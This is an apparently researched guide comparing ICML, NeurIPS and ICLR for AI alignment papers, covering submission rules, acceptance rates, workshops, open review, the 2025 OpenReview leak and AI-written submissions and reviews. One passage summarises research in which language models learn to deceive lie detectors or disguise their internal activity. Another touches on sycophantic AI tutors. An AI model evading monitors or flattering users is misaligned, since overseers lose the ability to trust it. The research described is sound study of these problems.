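# ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR compared as venues for AI alignment research

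## How the three conferences work and when papers are due

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) are the three main research conferences in machine learning. Each meets once a year for about a week and publishes several thousand papers reviewed by volunteers. ICML met in Seoul in July 2026. NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with official satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris, according to its newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026). ICLR is named after representation learning, better known as deep learning, but its call for papers covers every area of machine learning.

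All three conferences accept safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness and the evaluation of dangerous abilities. ICML lists safety, interpretability and robustness under "trustworthy machine learning", and ICLR lists safety alongside fairness and privacy.

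Computer scientists usually publish their work as conference papers, while researchers in most other sciences preview their work in conference talks and publish it in journals. The organisers of STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, say such meetings serve to select the top papers and give researchers a place to learn about new work. Conferences also run to a timetable, so authors know in advance when to expect a decision. Journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accept papers on a rolling schedule.

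Some papers accepted by journals can now also be presented at the conferences. NeurIPS (2026) is giving poster space to 88 such papers, 64 of them from TMLR. TMLR announced in October 2025 that selected papers could be presented at any of the three conferences. In June 2026 it also announced annual limits on how many papers an author may submit.

ICLR notes that institutions use paper acceptances in allocating jobs, grants and computing power, and that acceptance signals credibility to policymakers who can't check the research themselves. That credibility matters particularly to safety researchers who hope to influence regulators.

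### One paper through review

Suppose four researchers have a method for detecting when a language model is lying, and they submit a paper on it to the main track of NeurIPS 2026, the usual track for new results. Position papers and papers about evaluation have separate tracks, and workshops choose their own papers. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires each author to have a profile on OpenReview, the website where all three conferences collect submissions and reviews. OpenReview automatically activates profiles for people with institutional email addresses. Other profiles go through moderation, which can take two weeks, so independent researchers need to allow for the delay.

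The team submits its abstract and author list by the abstract deadline and uploads the paper two days later. It can't add or remove authors after the abstract deadline. The main text can be up to nine pages long at NeurIPS and ICLR and eight at ICML, not counting references and appendices. At NeurIPS the team also picks a contribution type, and reviewers adapt their criteria to it. One type is for negative results, which suits a paper showing that a proposed safety method fails, although NeurIPS expects the bar for such papers to be high.

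All three conferences use double-blind review, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. A paper that reveals its authors faces desk rejection, which means the organisers reject it for breaking a rule without judging its merits. At NeurIPS, reviewers give each paper an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), with separate marks for quality, clarity, significance and originality. An area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, then writes a first summary of what could change the outcome. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* introduced this summary as a pilot for 2026 to give authors better guidance before they reply.

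The NeurIPS response period has three phases. Authors first read the reviews and answer each one in up to 10,000 characters. The reviewers and area chair then see the answers and can ask more questions. Finally, the reviewers and area chair discuss the paper privately. Authors can report new results in their replies but can't revise the paper. ICLR lets authors upload new versions of up to ten pages throughout a two-week discussion, when the reviews are already public. Its process is therefore better suited to a paper whose main weakness is a missing experiment.

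The area chair settles on a recommendation with a senior area chair, and the program chairs oversee the result. Reviewers' scores inform the decision but don't determine it. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the NeurIPS chairs describe accepting papers that area chairs had defended against the reviewers, and rejecting highly rated papers after area chairs found faults the reviewers had missed. They also noticed reviewers raising scores just to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent or critical in the private discussion, so a raised score is weaker evidence of support than it appears.

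Reviewers' use of large language models (LLMs) is a newer source of doubt. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Dudík (2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a ban on LLMs or a policy allowing limited help. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. However, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a later survey admitted using an LLM, so the experiment measured the effect of the policy more than the effect of LLM use.

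Blind review also depends on OpenReview keeping names hidden. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, a user exploited a flaw in the site and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large subset of submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR restored every score to what it was before the authors replied and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended.

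### Preprints, archival publication and dual submission

An accepted paper is archival, meaning it counts as a formal publication and cannot be published again at another conference. PMLR publishes ICML's formal proceedings, and the 2026 volume, *Proceedings of the 43rd International Conference on Machine Learning*, came out on 29 September, eleven weeks after the meeting closed. Workshops without published proceedings are not archival, and all three conferences accept papers that have appeared at them.

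All three conferences let authors post a preprint, a version put online before or without peer review, with their names on it, so readers can see the work before review ends. But ICML forbids authors to advertise a paper as an ICML submission during review, and NeurIPS may treat "aggressive advertising" as a breach of blind review. Both tell reviewers not to try to find out who the authors are. But a reviewer who follows the field closely may well recognise a much-discussed preprint, so review is less anonymous for well-known groups than the rules suggest.

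Authors may not have the same paper under review at two archival venues at once, whether conferences or journals, and breaking this rule can lead to desk rejection. They can submit the paper elsewhere once the first venue rejects it or they withdraw it. Rejected ICLR submissions stay online, but ICLR's author guidelines class them as non-archival, so authors can still send them to other venues.

### Sizes and acceptance rates

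The figures below come from ICLR's review of its 2026 process, ICML's fact sheet (2026) and the NeurIPS chairs' account of 2025, so the NeurIPS row is a year older than the others.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026, main track | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |

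These rates are too close to give much reason to prefer one conference, and they depend heavily on which papers are in the denominator. ICLR's 27.4% is a share of all valid submissions. Authors withdrew 5,042 of those, and the organisers desk-rejected 779. ICLR accepted 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision. (The three groups add up to 59 more than the total, so some papers probably fall into two of them.) Authors with poor reviews have the most reason to withdraw, so the higher figure is not evidence that staying in improves a paper's chances. It is also not directly comparable with NeurIPS's 24.5%, which has a different denominator.

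STOC's organisers put the number of submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, three times the previous year's, but don't say whether that counts registered abstracts or complete papers. ICLR announces its decisions on 16 December.

### The yearly cycle

The deadlines are staggered, so a paper can move from one conference to the next. The dates below cover ICML 2026, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML 2027. The ICML 2026 decision date comes from AI Scholar's *ICML 2026*, an unofficial listing.

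| Conference | Abstract due | Paper due | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | 23 January 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 4 May 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| ICLR 2027 | 18 September 2026 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 |
| ICML 2027 | 14 January 2027 | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 (provisional) |

ICLR's author guidelines list earlier dates, with papers due on 16 September. The call for papers and ICLR's front page list the same later dates.

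If the lie-detection team had first tried ICML 2026, a rejection on 30 April would have left four days to register an abstract with NeurIPS and six to revise the paper. That is enough time to fix the writing but rarely enough to run new experiments. NeurIPS then took twenty weeks to decide, compared with about thirteen at ICML and twelve at ICLR. A second rejection on 24 September would have come one day before ICLR's paper deadline but six days after its abstract deadline. The team could then have submitted to ICLR only if it had registered an abstract there while NeurIPS was still considering the paper.

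It is unclear whether the rules permitted this. NeurIPS prohibits "submitting the same work to another archival venue" during its own review, and ICLR prohibits parallel submission, but neither rule settles whether registering an abstract counts as submitting. It might not count, because an abstract is not yet a paper and ICLR deletes an entry that its authors withdraw before the paper deadline. However, ICLR calls this step abstract submission, requires the abstract to be genuine, removes placeholders, and uses the abstract to match papers with reviewers. A cautious team would have asked the program chairs of both conferences in writing, or withdrawn from NeurIPS by 18 September if the reviews looked hopeless.

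A team that did neither had to wait for ICML 2027, with papers due 120 days after the NeurIPS decision. A team that submitted to ICLR and is rejected on 16 December will have 37 days before the same ICML deadline. By then the paper will have spent most of a year under review, and a result about one model can become much less interesting in that time, so there is a strong case for posting a preprint at the start. If NeurIPS 2027 keeps an abstract deadline of 4 May, a team that ICML rejects on 3 May will have one day to submit an abstract.

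### Entry rules and the duty to review

For ICLR 2027, an author may appear on at most one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer needs at least one accepted paper at a listed venue. The list covers the three conferences, TMLR and the main venues in language processing, computer vision, robotics and general AI. It excludes security conferences and the Conference on Language Modeling. An experienced security researcher or philosopher turning to AI safety may therefore not qualify. If an author exceeds the limit, ICLR desk-rejects the excess papers, chosen at random.

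The restriction does not apply to a paper with at least one qualified co-author, which matters to training programs that pair beginners with established mentors. Such a paper needs an author who registers to review at least three papers, and anyone on three or more submissions must review at least six. No author may appear on more than 20 submissions.

ICLR published the figures behind these limits. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these, and accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. About 40% of the submissions with no author on the committee came from people who had submitted more than one such paper, so a one-paper limit would not have affected most of them.

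The figures support the policy only roughly. ICLR counted papers without an author on the 2026 committee, but the new rule depends on publication record, so an experienced researcher who did not review that year would be included in the figures but not limited by the rule. The percentages also don't match the overall count well. A quarter of a fifth of 19,525 is about 980 desk rejections, but ICLR reported 779 in all. ICLR concedes that the limit will hurt some good authors, including junior researchers with a backlog of papers to resubmit, and that it could tempt beginners to offer authorship to qualified people who did no work.

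ICML 2026 had no comparable limit on newcomers. Each submission had to name one qualified author as a reviewer, and an author could be named on at most two of their own papers. A paper was exempt if it had no qualified authors, or if every qualified author was already named on two papers or serving as an organiser. Authors with four or more submissions had to review in any case. A group of first-time authors could therefore submit several papers without having to review.

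Shared authorship was the larger risk at ICML in 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that one paper that abused the process, for instance with low-quality AI-generated text, could lead to desk rejection of every paper by any of its authors. A mentor who co-authors many student papers therefore has reason to read them all. Huang, Mairal and colleagues have since announced changes in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, so authors aiming for the January deadline will need the newer rules.

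At NeurIPS, authors who also review cannot see the reviews of their own papers until they finish their assigned reviews or the last two days of the reply period begin. If they are grossly negligent as reviewers, their own papers can be rejected. In 2025 the chairs reversed decisions in 11 such cases.

### Attendance

ICML made attendance optional for authors in 2026. They could present in person or only publish in the proceedings, with equal eligibility for awards, as long as one author bought a virtual registration. NeurIPS requires authors to present a poster in person in Sydney, Atlanta or Paris, and a virtual pass is not enough. Authors with serious extenuating circumstances can send a substitute, but if nobody registers and presents, NeurIPS can revoke the acceptance. ICLR's 2027 call for papers contains no attendance rule.

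For a team without a travel budget, or with members who may not get a visa, this matters more than any difference in acceptance rates. But a proceedings-only paper gets no poster or talk, and more than 20,000 people came to Seoul.

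## Position papers, evaluation papers and workshops

Suppose the lie-detection team has three things to publish besides its main experiment, each best suited to a different submission route. It has built a benchmark, a standard set of test conversations in which models lie. It wants to argue that governments should require lie-detection tests before companies release a model. It also has early results from a second method.

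| Part of the project | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Main track | Main track | Main track |
| Benchmark | Evaluations and Datasets track | Main track, under "evaluation" | Main track, under "datasets and benchmarks" |
| Policy argument | Position track | Position track | No position track; perhaps a blog post |
| Early results | Workshop | Workshop | Workshop |

*The Obfuscation Atlas*, a main-track paper close to the team's experiment, received an honourable mention at ICML 2026. Taufeeque, Heimersheim, Gleave and Cundy trained language models against lie detectors that read a model's internal activity, using coding tasks on which models tend to cheat. Some models continued to deceive openly, while others learned to disguise their internal activity or their behaviour. Combining a strong penalty for detected lies with a penalty for drifting far from the original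 model reduced the problem. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) praised the paper's mix of experiment and proof but remarked that talk of a model's "honesty" can seem anthropomorphic. Safety authors can expect the same criticism from other reviewers.

Splitting a project into several papers carries some risk. ICML treats simultaneous submissions that share authors as prior work, and may reject one if it adds too little to the other. NeurIPS forbids sending a paper to two tracks at once and does not move papers between tracks, so a team that chooses the wrong track can miss that year's conference.

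### Position papers

In a position paper, authors argue for a view about what the field should do, and reviewers judge the paper mainly on its argument. ICML began its position paper track in 2024 (Wagstaff, *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, 2023), and NeurIPS followed in 2025.

ICML and NeurIPS want somewhat different position papers. ICML asks reviewers whether a position is likely to inspire constructive discussion, whether or not they agree with it. Papers must include an "Alternative Views" section that answers at least one credible opposing position. Reviewers also check for a call to action that makes clear who should do what. NeurIPS encourages a section on opposing views but does not require one. In 2026, its track chairs put more emphasis on how well authors argue and asked them to show that a topic deserves discussion instead of assuming it (NeurIPS, 2026).

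NeurIPS is also stricter about fit. Authors write up to 250 words on why their paper belongs in the position track, and the chairs may reject a paper that clearly meets another track's criteria. In their ICML 2026 position paper, Kasneci and Kasneci argue that AI tutors need tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, and introduce one. At NeurIPS they would have had to explain why the paper did not belong with the evaluation papers. The lie-detection team would do well to keep its benchmark secondary to the argument in its policy paper, even at ICML, which discourages technical papers with only a minor persuasive element.

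Researchers from outside machine learning may find ICML easier to submit to, because it exempts position papers from having to supply a reviewer. NeurIPS explicitly welcomes methods from other disciplines, but it still requires technical evidence for claims about machine learning systems, even when the cause is urgent.

ICML gave its 2026 Outstanding Position Paper Award to a criticism of alignment research. In *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building A Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the methods for preventing harmful output work equally well for censorship. They examine three points where developers can intervene: filtering the training data, adjusting the trained model, and controlling it while people use it. Filtering takes substantial resources and changes the model deeply, whereas editing a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives)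 takes few and is easy to reverse.

Two of the paper's cases fit its argument well. China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models should refuse, about half of them aimed at political content, and edits to the system prompt of Elon Musk's Grok steered its political answers. The third case is weaker support. Western models censor themselves when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because years of state censorship shaped their training data. This self-censorship is a real problem, but no one caused it by misusing an alignment method, and the paper's stated concern is deliberate misuse.

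Ball and Hackemann call for independent tests of what models suppress, competition between model providers, and more openness from researchers about how others could misuse their work. They do not want alignment research to stop. Agarwal and colleagues praised the evidence and the fact that the argument applies to any present or future authority. The award is good evidence that ICML's position track will reward authors who challenge the safety field itself.

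In *"AI Alignment" Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, another 2026 ICML position paper, Jha, Švarc and Bagiński distinguish three concepts of alignment, each with its own research program, and argue that work which advances alignment in one sense can set it back in another. They trace this conflict to different beliefs about where the danger lies, as well as to different methods and values. They advise researchers to separate the ideal of alignment from the proxies they measure in experiments, describe possible harms more precisely, and state the non-technical assumptions behind their work. A main-track reviewer looking for new results would have little to assess in such a paper.

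### The NeurIPS pilot and AI-written papers

The first NeurIPS position track received nearly 700 submissions, considered 496 after withdrawals and desk rejections, and accepted 40, or about 8% (NeurIPS, 2025). The chairs kept the number low so that they could give each accepted paper more attention and help with presentation. They later acknowledged complaints that this had limited the range of views.

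About 35% of reviewers were unresponsive, and decisions came so late that some authors missed deadlines elsewhere. Authors filled in a survey instead of discussing their papers with reviewers. For 2026, NeurIPS restored the discussion, adopted the main track's timetable and drew reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks. It also said it wanted more consistent acceptance rates across tracks, so the 8% acceptance rate is a poor guide to a paper's chances now.

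AI-written text became a new difficulty in 2026. NeurIPS required humans to write position papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The chairs reasoned that polished AI text can stray from what its authors meant and leaves the checking to reviewers. ICML, by contrast, lets authors use AI to write any paper, including position papers, as long as they take responsibility for the result.

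To enforce the rule, NeurIPS (2026) ran 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram divides a paper into passages, estimates the probability that each contains AI-written text, and flags passages with a probability above 0.75. A paper's score is the share of its passages that Pangram flags. With the standard passages of 250 to 350 words, 273 papers (28.2%) scored 100%.

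A paper can score 100% even if AI didn't write all of it, because a few AI-written sentences may be enough to flag a long passage. The chairs therefore switched to passages of about 100 words, which cut the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. Using shorter passages also means missing more AI writing. Only seven of ten papers that the chairs had ChatGPT write scored at least 90%.

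The chairs desk-rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, with no ordinary right of appeal. Of these, 77 scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with another rejected paper or with several solo submissions. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or left the question unanswered. Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors had until 15 June to show, from the paper's version history, that the ideas were their own and that they had checked the AI's edits.

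Pangram gave none of 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, a score as high as 50%. Those papers predate ChatGPT, so they are a fair test for false alarms. A sample of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 or 2%, but audits of Pangram put the rate below 0.1%.

There is less evidence on how Pangram treats permitted editing. The chairs took ten 100-word extracts from older papers and had one OpenAI model edit or rewrite them in various ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones, but ten extracts are a small sample on which to base decisions about hundreds of authors. Pangram also measures how text reads, which doesn't show who thought of the argument. The chairs admit that it is often hard to distinguish careful heavy users of AI from careless ones, and they put the burden of proof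 on authors.

The figures are strong evidence that AI writing was widespread. They are weaker grounds for rejecting the 22 papers in the lowest band, because an author whom Pangram wrongly flagged would truthfully deny using AI, and the chairs counted that denial against the paper. Anyone planning to submit to this track would benefit from writing in software that keeps a version history.

AI writing is spreading beyond position papers. In samples of 996 submissions a year to the NeurIPS track for evaluation papers, the share scoring at least 50% for AI writing, with standard passages, rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026.

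### Evaluation papers

Evaluation papers are about how researchers measure AI systems. NeurIPS has a separate track for them, which it called Datasets and Benchmarks until 2026 and now calls Evaluations and Datasets. Under the old name, the typical contribution was a new dataset or benchmark. NeurIPS still welcomes both, but it now treats evaluation as a research subject in itself, so authors can also submit a study of how well an existing test works (NeurIPS, 2026).

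The new definition of evaluation explicitly covers audits and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The track also welcomes negative results and doesn't require a new model or a better score than earlier work. This helps safety researchers, whose most useful finding is sometimes that a test gives false reassurance. For example, a paper showing that a popular deception benchmark mostly measures factual errors would now fit the track, but its authors might once have sent it to the main track.

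In return, authors must explain which claims their evaluation supports, under what assumptions and with what limits. The lie-detection team, for example, might say that a good score on its benchmark shows a detector can catch short false statements about facts the model knows. The same score would be little evidence that the detector can catch a model that conceals a plan over several days of work.

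The official NeurIPS call now makes double-blind review the default, although authors can choose single-blind review, in which reviewers see their names, if they can't anonymise a dataset. Reviewers must be able to access the data from the start without asking the authors for it. Authors must submit code if their main contribution is a reusable tool such as a benchmark suite, but not if it is an analysis or a critique.

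Data and code for accepted papers must be public by the deadline for the final version. This is awkward for some safety research, because companies could train on published test conversations, by accident or on purpose, and a test of dangerous biological knowledge could spread that knowledge. The track's call contains no exception for hazardous material, so researchers in this position should write to the track chairs before submitting.

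Neither ICML nor ICLR has a separate track for evaluation papers. ICML's main track covers evaluation, including studies of whether tests are valid and whether results replicate, and ICLR lists datasets and benchmarks among its ordinary subjects. Both conferences review a benchmark through the same process as a new training method. NeurIPS is the safest choice for a critique of existing tests that proposes no new method, because it specifically invites such critiques in its call for papers.

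ICLR's call for papers mentions no position track either. The nearest alternative is its blog post track, whose authors can present accepted posts as posters at the conference. The 2026 *Call For Blogposts* invited new perspectives on existing work, analyses of AI's effects on society, and ideas that the authors had tried without success. It excluded "politically motivated" posts and posts that advertise the authors' own earlier papers. The team's case for compulsory testing might break both rules, but an account of why its first lie detector failed would suit the track.

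### Workshops

A workshop is a one-day meeting on a single subject, attached to a conference but run by its own organisers. ICML wants its workshops to focus more on new ideas and open problems than the main conference does, so they suit the team's early results.

Most workshops are not archival, so researchers can submit results presented there to a conference afterwards. ICML's *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026), a workshop on safety, governance and social benefit, also accepted papers under review elsewhere. Its organisers warned authors to check the other venue's rules, because CVPR, a computer vision conference, counts a peer-reviewed workshop paper of more than four pages as published even if the workshop does not.

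That workshop took papers of two to eight pages, due on 9 May, three days after the NeurIPS deadline. The team could have sent the same paper to both and heard from the workshop on 1 June, nearly four months before the NeurIPS decision. NeurIPS suggested a 29 August deadline for papers at its own 2026 workshops, almost four weeks before the main-track decisions, so a team that wanted a workshop as a fallback usually had to apply while its paper was still under review.

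ICML 2026 had 44 workshops after the main conference (Neu and Paquette, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*). Besides Trustworthy AI for Good, they included the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop and Failure Modes in Agentic AI. The organisers of Failure Modes in Agentic AI asked for small, reproducible examples of AI agents going wrong, and for fixes that others can verify.

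The 40 workshops in ICLR's *Downloads 2026* include Principled Design for Trustworthy AI, which covers interpretability, robustness and safety, and Agents in the Wild, which covers the safety and security of AI agents. Others cover self-improving AI and fairness in alignment methods. Despite its title, the Representational Alignment workshop belongs to a field that compares how different minds and models represent information, which is a separate question from whether an AI system pursues what people intend.

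NeurIPS hosted a general ML Safety Workshop in 2022, when one meeting could still cover most of the field. For 2026, it accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, more than ICML and ICLR held combined (NeurIPS, 2026). The workshops are split between Sydney (48), Paris (28) and Atlanta (26) and run from 11 to 13 December. A workshop may be on a different continent from an author's main-track poster, so authors may want to check the city before booking.

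### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

The workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, has met at ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026. According to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, over 600 people attended the 2025 meeting. Submissions rose from 143 to 320 and then to 801, with the last increase taking only seven months.

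The venue had room for about 200 posters in 2026. To avoid rejecting good papers for lack of space, the organisers accepted some as virtual posters, so acceptance no longer guarantees a chance to discuss the work in person.

Part of the growth came from people working alone or submitting several papers. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The share from people who were first author on more than one paper rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. The organisers, all specialists in the subject, sometimes could not work out what an abstract claimed after reading it three times.

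They screened the 2026 submissions before review, using Pangram to find abstracts that looked heavily AI-written and a second program to find invented references. One of them then read every flagged paper. They desk-rejected 59, all for an incomprehensible abstract or flagrantly false citations. This policy is gentler than the NeurIPS position track's, because a high Pangram score only led to a person reading the paper.

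Later the organisers ran every paper and review from all three meetings through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and found that AI-written text had become much more common. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, the workshop's top tier, had less than a quarter of their text flagged, while rejected papers had the most. Some of that pattern arose because the organisers had used Pangram to help select papers for desk rejection. But papers that read as heavily AI-written also had a much lower acceptance rate, which suggests that reviewers and area chairs could often recognise weak work.

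In 2024 nearly all reviews read as human-written. By 2026 Pangram flagged at least one passage as AI-written in half of reviews, and flagged 17% of reviews in full. Heavily AI-written papers received an average score of 3.82 from reviews that read as AI-written and 3.08 from human-written reviews.

Differences between the papers might explain that gap, so the organisers looked at 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received both kinds of review. Scores in the AI-written reviews averaged 1.38 points higher than those in the other reviews of the same paper. This comparison is better, but the sample is small and reviewers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. People who let a chatbot write their reviews may already be more generous or less attentive. For the lie-detection team, this is a reason to give little weight to a flattering workshop review that discusses nothing specific in the paper.

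The organisers propose that workshops publish the authors' names on every submission after review, including rejected ones, as ICLR already does. They expect people to take more care over work that will stay attached to their names. When they asked for permission to publish the most heavily flagged abstracts as examples, nearly all the authors refused.

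## What each conference makes public about its reviewing

"Open review" can mean that a conference publishes submissions while they are under review, publishes the reviews afterwards, publishes the papers it rejects, or names the people involved. ICLR does most of these things for every paper, while ICML and NeurIPS mainly publish material about accepted papers. The table shows the rules for ICLR 2027, ICML 2026 and NeurIPS 2026.

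| | ICLR | ICML | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions during review | Public, without authors' names | Private | Private |
| Reviews and discussion with authors | Public for all papers, from the start of the discussion | Public after the decision, for accepted papers | Public after the decision, for accepted papers |
| Rejected papers | Public | Private unless the authors opt in | Private unless the authors opt in within two weeks |
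| Authors' names on rejected papers | Public | Not specified | Public if the authors opt in |
| Reviewers' names | Private | Private | Private |

ICLR has named every paper's authors since it first adopted open review. ICML began publishing reviews only in 2025, and for accepted papers it now also publishes the original submission, so readers can see what changed during review. During ICLR's discussion period, anyone logged in to OpenReview can comment on a paper, but outsiders must use their own names.

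NeurIPS publishes reviewers' discussion with the authors but not the private discussion that follows. A reviewer who raises a score in public may still criticise the paper in private, so the public reviews can be more favourable than the reviewers' final opinions.

### What the rules mean for a safety paper

Suppose reviewers doubt that a team's lie detector works on more than one family of models. ICLR publishes that objection and the authors' reply even if it rejects the paper, so a government official considering the detector can read both. ICML and NeurIPS publish them only if the paper is accepted or its authors opt in. A team could post a rejected paper as a preprint without mentioning the objections.

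ICLR also makes criticism available early. It released the current round's reviews on 5 November, six weeks before decisions. Other researchers can cite a paper under review through an entry that omits the authors' names. The extra visibility helps most authors little, because all three conferences let them post preprints under their names. The early criticism is more useful, especially for a safety method that companies might adopt quickly.

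If ICLR rejects the team's paper on 16 December, the paper, its reviews and the four authors' names will stay online. Withdrawing the paper wouldn't keep the names private, because ICLR reveals them as soon as a paper is withdrawn. Public rejections are common, though, since more than two-thirds of submissions to ICLR 2026 were rejected or withdrawn.

The larger risk is that a paper's earlier reviews influence its new reviewers. In 2025 ICML told reviewers not to search the internet for papers they were assigned. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, but anyone who has already read them may continue reviewing the paper. Neither conference can easily enforce its rule.

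Authors whose results could be misused need to be more careful. If the team's appendix contained prompts that defeat a company's lie detector, the team could not delete them after ICLR's paper deadline. ICML would keep a rejected paper private but would publish the original submission of an accepted one, including supplementary material, so the prompts would become public even if the team removed them from the final version.

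NeurIPS asks authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, which usually means giving the owner time to fix the flaw before publication. A team submitting to ICLR should complete that process before the paper deadline. ICLR partly solves the problem for dangerous code by letting authors post a link in a comment that only the paper's reviewers and area chairs can see.

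Even private submissions can leak. HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026) reported that an attacker had downloaded about 500 papers submitted to CCS, a computer security conference that uses HotCRP's reviewing site. Authors should leave the most dangerous details out of a submission to any conference.

### The arguments for and against openness

ICLR's chairs argue that people who submit a paper for volunteers to review should be willing to have their names on it, whatever the outcome. The mechanistic interpretability workshop's organisers reached a similar conclusion. ICLR's chairs also invite outsiders to analyse the public reviews, which could expose problems that the conference's organisers have missed or would prefer not to discuss.

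In the survey *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 85% to 90% of respondents supported partly or fully open policies, but only 25% to 40% supported fully open ones, depending on the policy. Partial openness, as at ICML and NeurIPS, was therefore more popular than full openness, as at ICLR. About 70% thought that publishing rejected papers with their authors' names could deter low-quality AI-generated submissions.

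That is evidence of what researchers believe, but it doesn't show that naming authors deters weak submissions. ICLR has always named them, yet it still had to limit submissions for 2027. It might have received even more weak papers without the policy, but there is no comparable conference to test this against.

The main argument against openness is that reviews are often unreliable but stay on record permanently, so a careless one can count against an author for years. This matters more to a newcomer with one paper than to a professor with a hundred. The survey's respondents also worried about bias against resubmitted papers.

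A conference could reduce these drawbacks by publishing rejected papers and their reviews without names. Readers would still see the objections, and outsiders could still study the reviewing. But the conference would lose whatever deterrent effect names have, and anyone could find out who wrote a paper that was also online as a preprint.

### The OpenReview leak of November 2025

On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned that a flaw in OpenReview's API, which lets other programs request data from the site, exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed the flaw within about an hour of ICLR's warning, but people had already used it to collect details of more than 10,000 ICLR submissions, which ICLR put at 45% of the conference.

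The data soon circulated online. ICLR sent takedown requests, and all the public copies it knew of were offline by 1 December. Early on 28 November, its organisers found public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. They deleted the comments, and OpenReview blocked the commenter.

Some authors and reviewers may have tried to collude. Third parties harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR also received reports that people might have known about the flaw since 11 November, the day it released the reviews, so it could not assume that any part of the discussion was unaffected.

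ICLR froze the discussion with six days left and undid every change made to reviews and scores since the discussion began. It also replaced the area chairs so that anyone trying to influence a decision would no longer know whom to approach. It had considered starting again with new reviewers, but decided that this would create too much extra work and disrupt other conferences.

The new area chairs could still read what authors and reviewers had written. ICLR gave them until 6 January to write recommendations and grouped them in threes to discuss difficult cases. It also banned the person who had shared the data widely and rejected papers by members of its community who had colluded or harassed others. In its later review of the process, ICLR reported that many of the cases involved people from outside that community.

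The same review found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in previous years. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole but is weak evidence about individual papers. An author who had persuaded a sceptical reviewer lost the higher score and had to hope the new area chair would notice that the reviewer had changed their mind.

A software fault, not ICLR's openness policy, caused the leak. ICLR had never intended to publish reviewers' names, and the same fault exposed people at conferences with more private reviewing. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* described exposed identities "across many conferences", and ACL, an association that runs language-processing conferences, threatened multi-year bans for anyone who used the data.

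However, ICLR's public comments probably made the harm somewhat worse. One person used them to post reviewers' names beside the papers they had judged, where any reader could see them. Public reviews may also have helped outsiders choose targets by showing which reviews were hostile. But the dataset was circulating before ICLR found the comments, and authors at any conference can read the reviews of their papers. Closing public comments would have limited the exposure but not prevented the bribes or threats.

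### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

Shortly before the leak, authors had begun sharing reviews that looked as if a chatbot had written them. One reviewer complained of "too much empty space", probably because an LLM had failed to read the paper's figures. Another had pasted in the chatbot's introductory remarks along with its questions.

Because all the reviews were public, Pangram Labs, which makes an AI-text detector, could sort every one into five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that Pangram labelled 21% of them, or roughly 16,000, as fully AI-generated. One team withdrew a promising paper after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram labelled fully AI-generated.

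That case seems to have been unusual, because the AI-generated reviews tended to give higher scores, while earlier analyses by other researchers found the opposite. The effect on scores is therefore uncertain. Pangram appears to have missed some reviews that were clearly AI-generated.

In a test Dudík cites, five detectors run on 50,156 reviews often labelled human reviews as LLM-written when an LLM had only polished them. Even a 1% error rate would wrongly flag 600 of 60,000 human-written reviews. A reviewer might also read a paper closely, write notes and ask a chatbot to turn them into prose. The 21% figure is good evidence that AI-written text was common, but weaker evidence that a fifth of reviewers let AI judge the papers for them.

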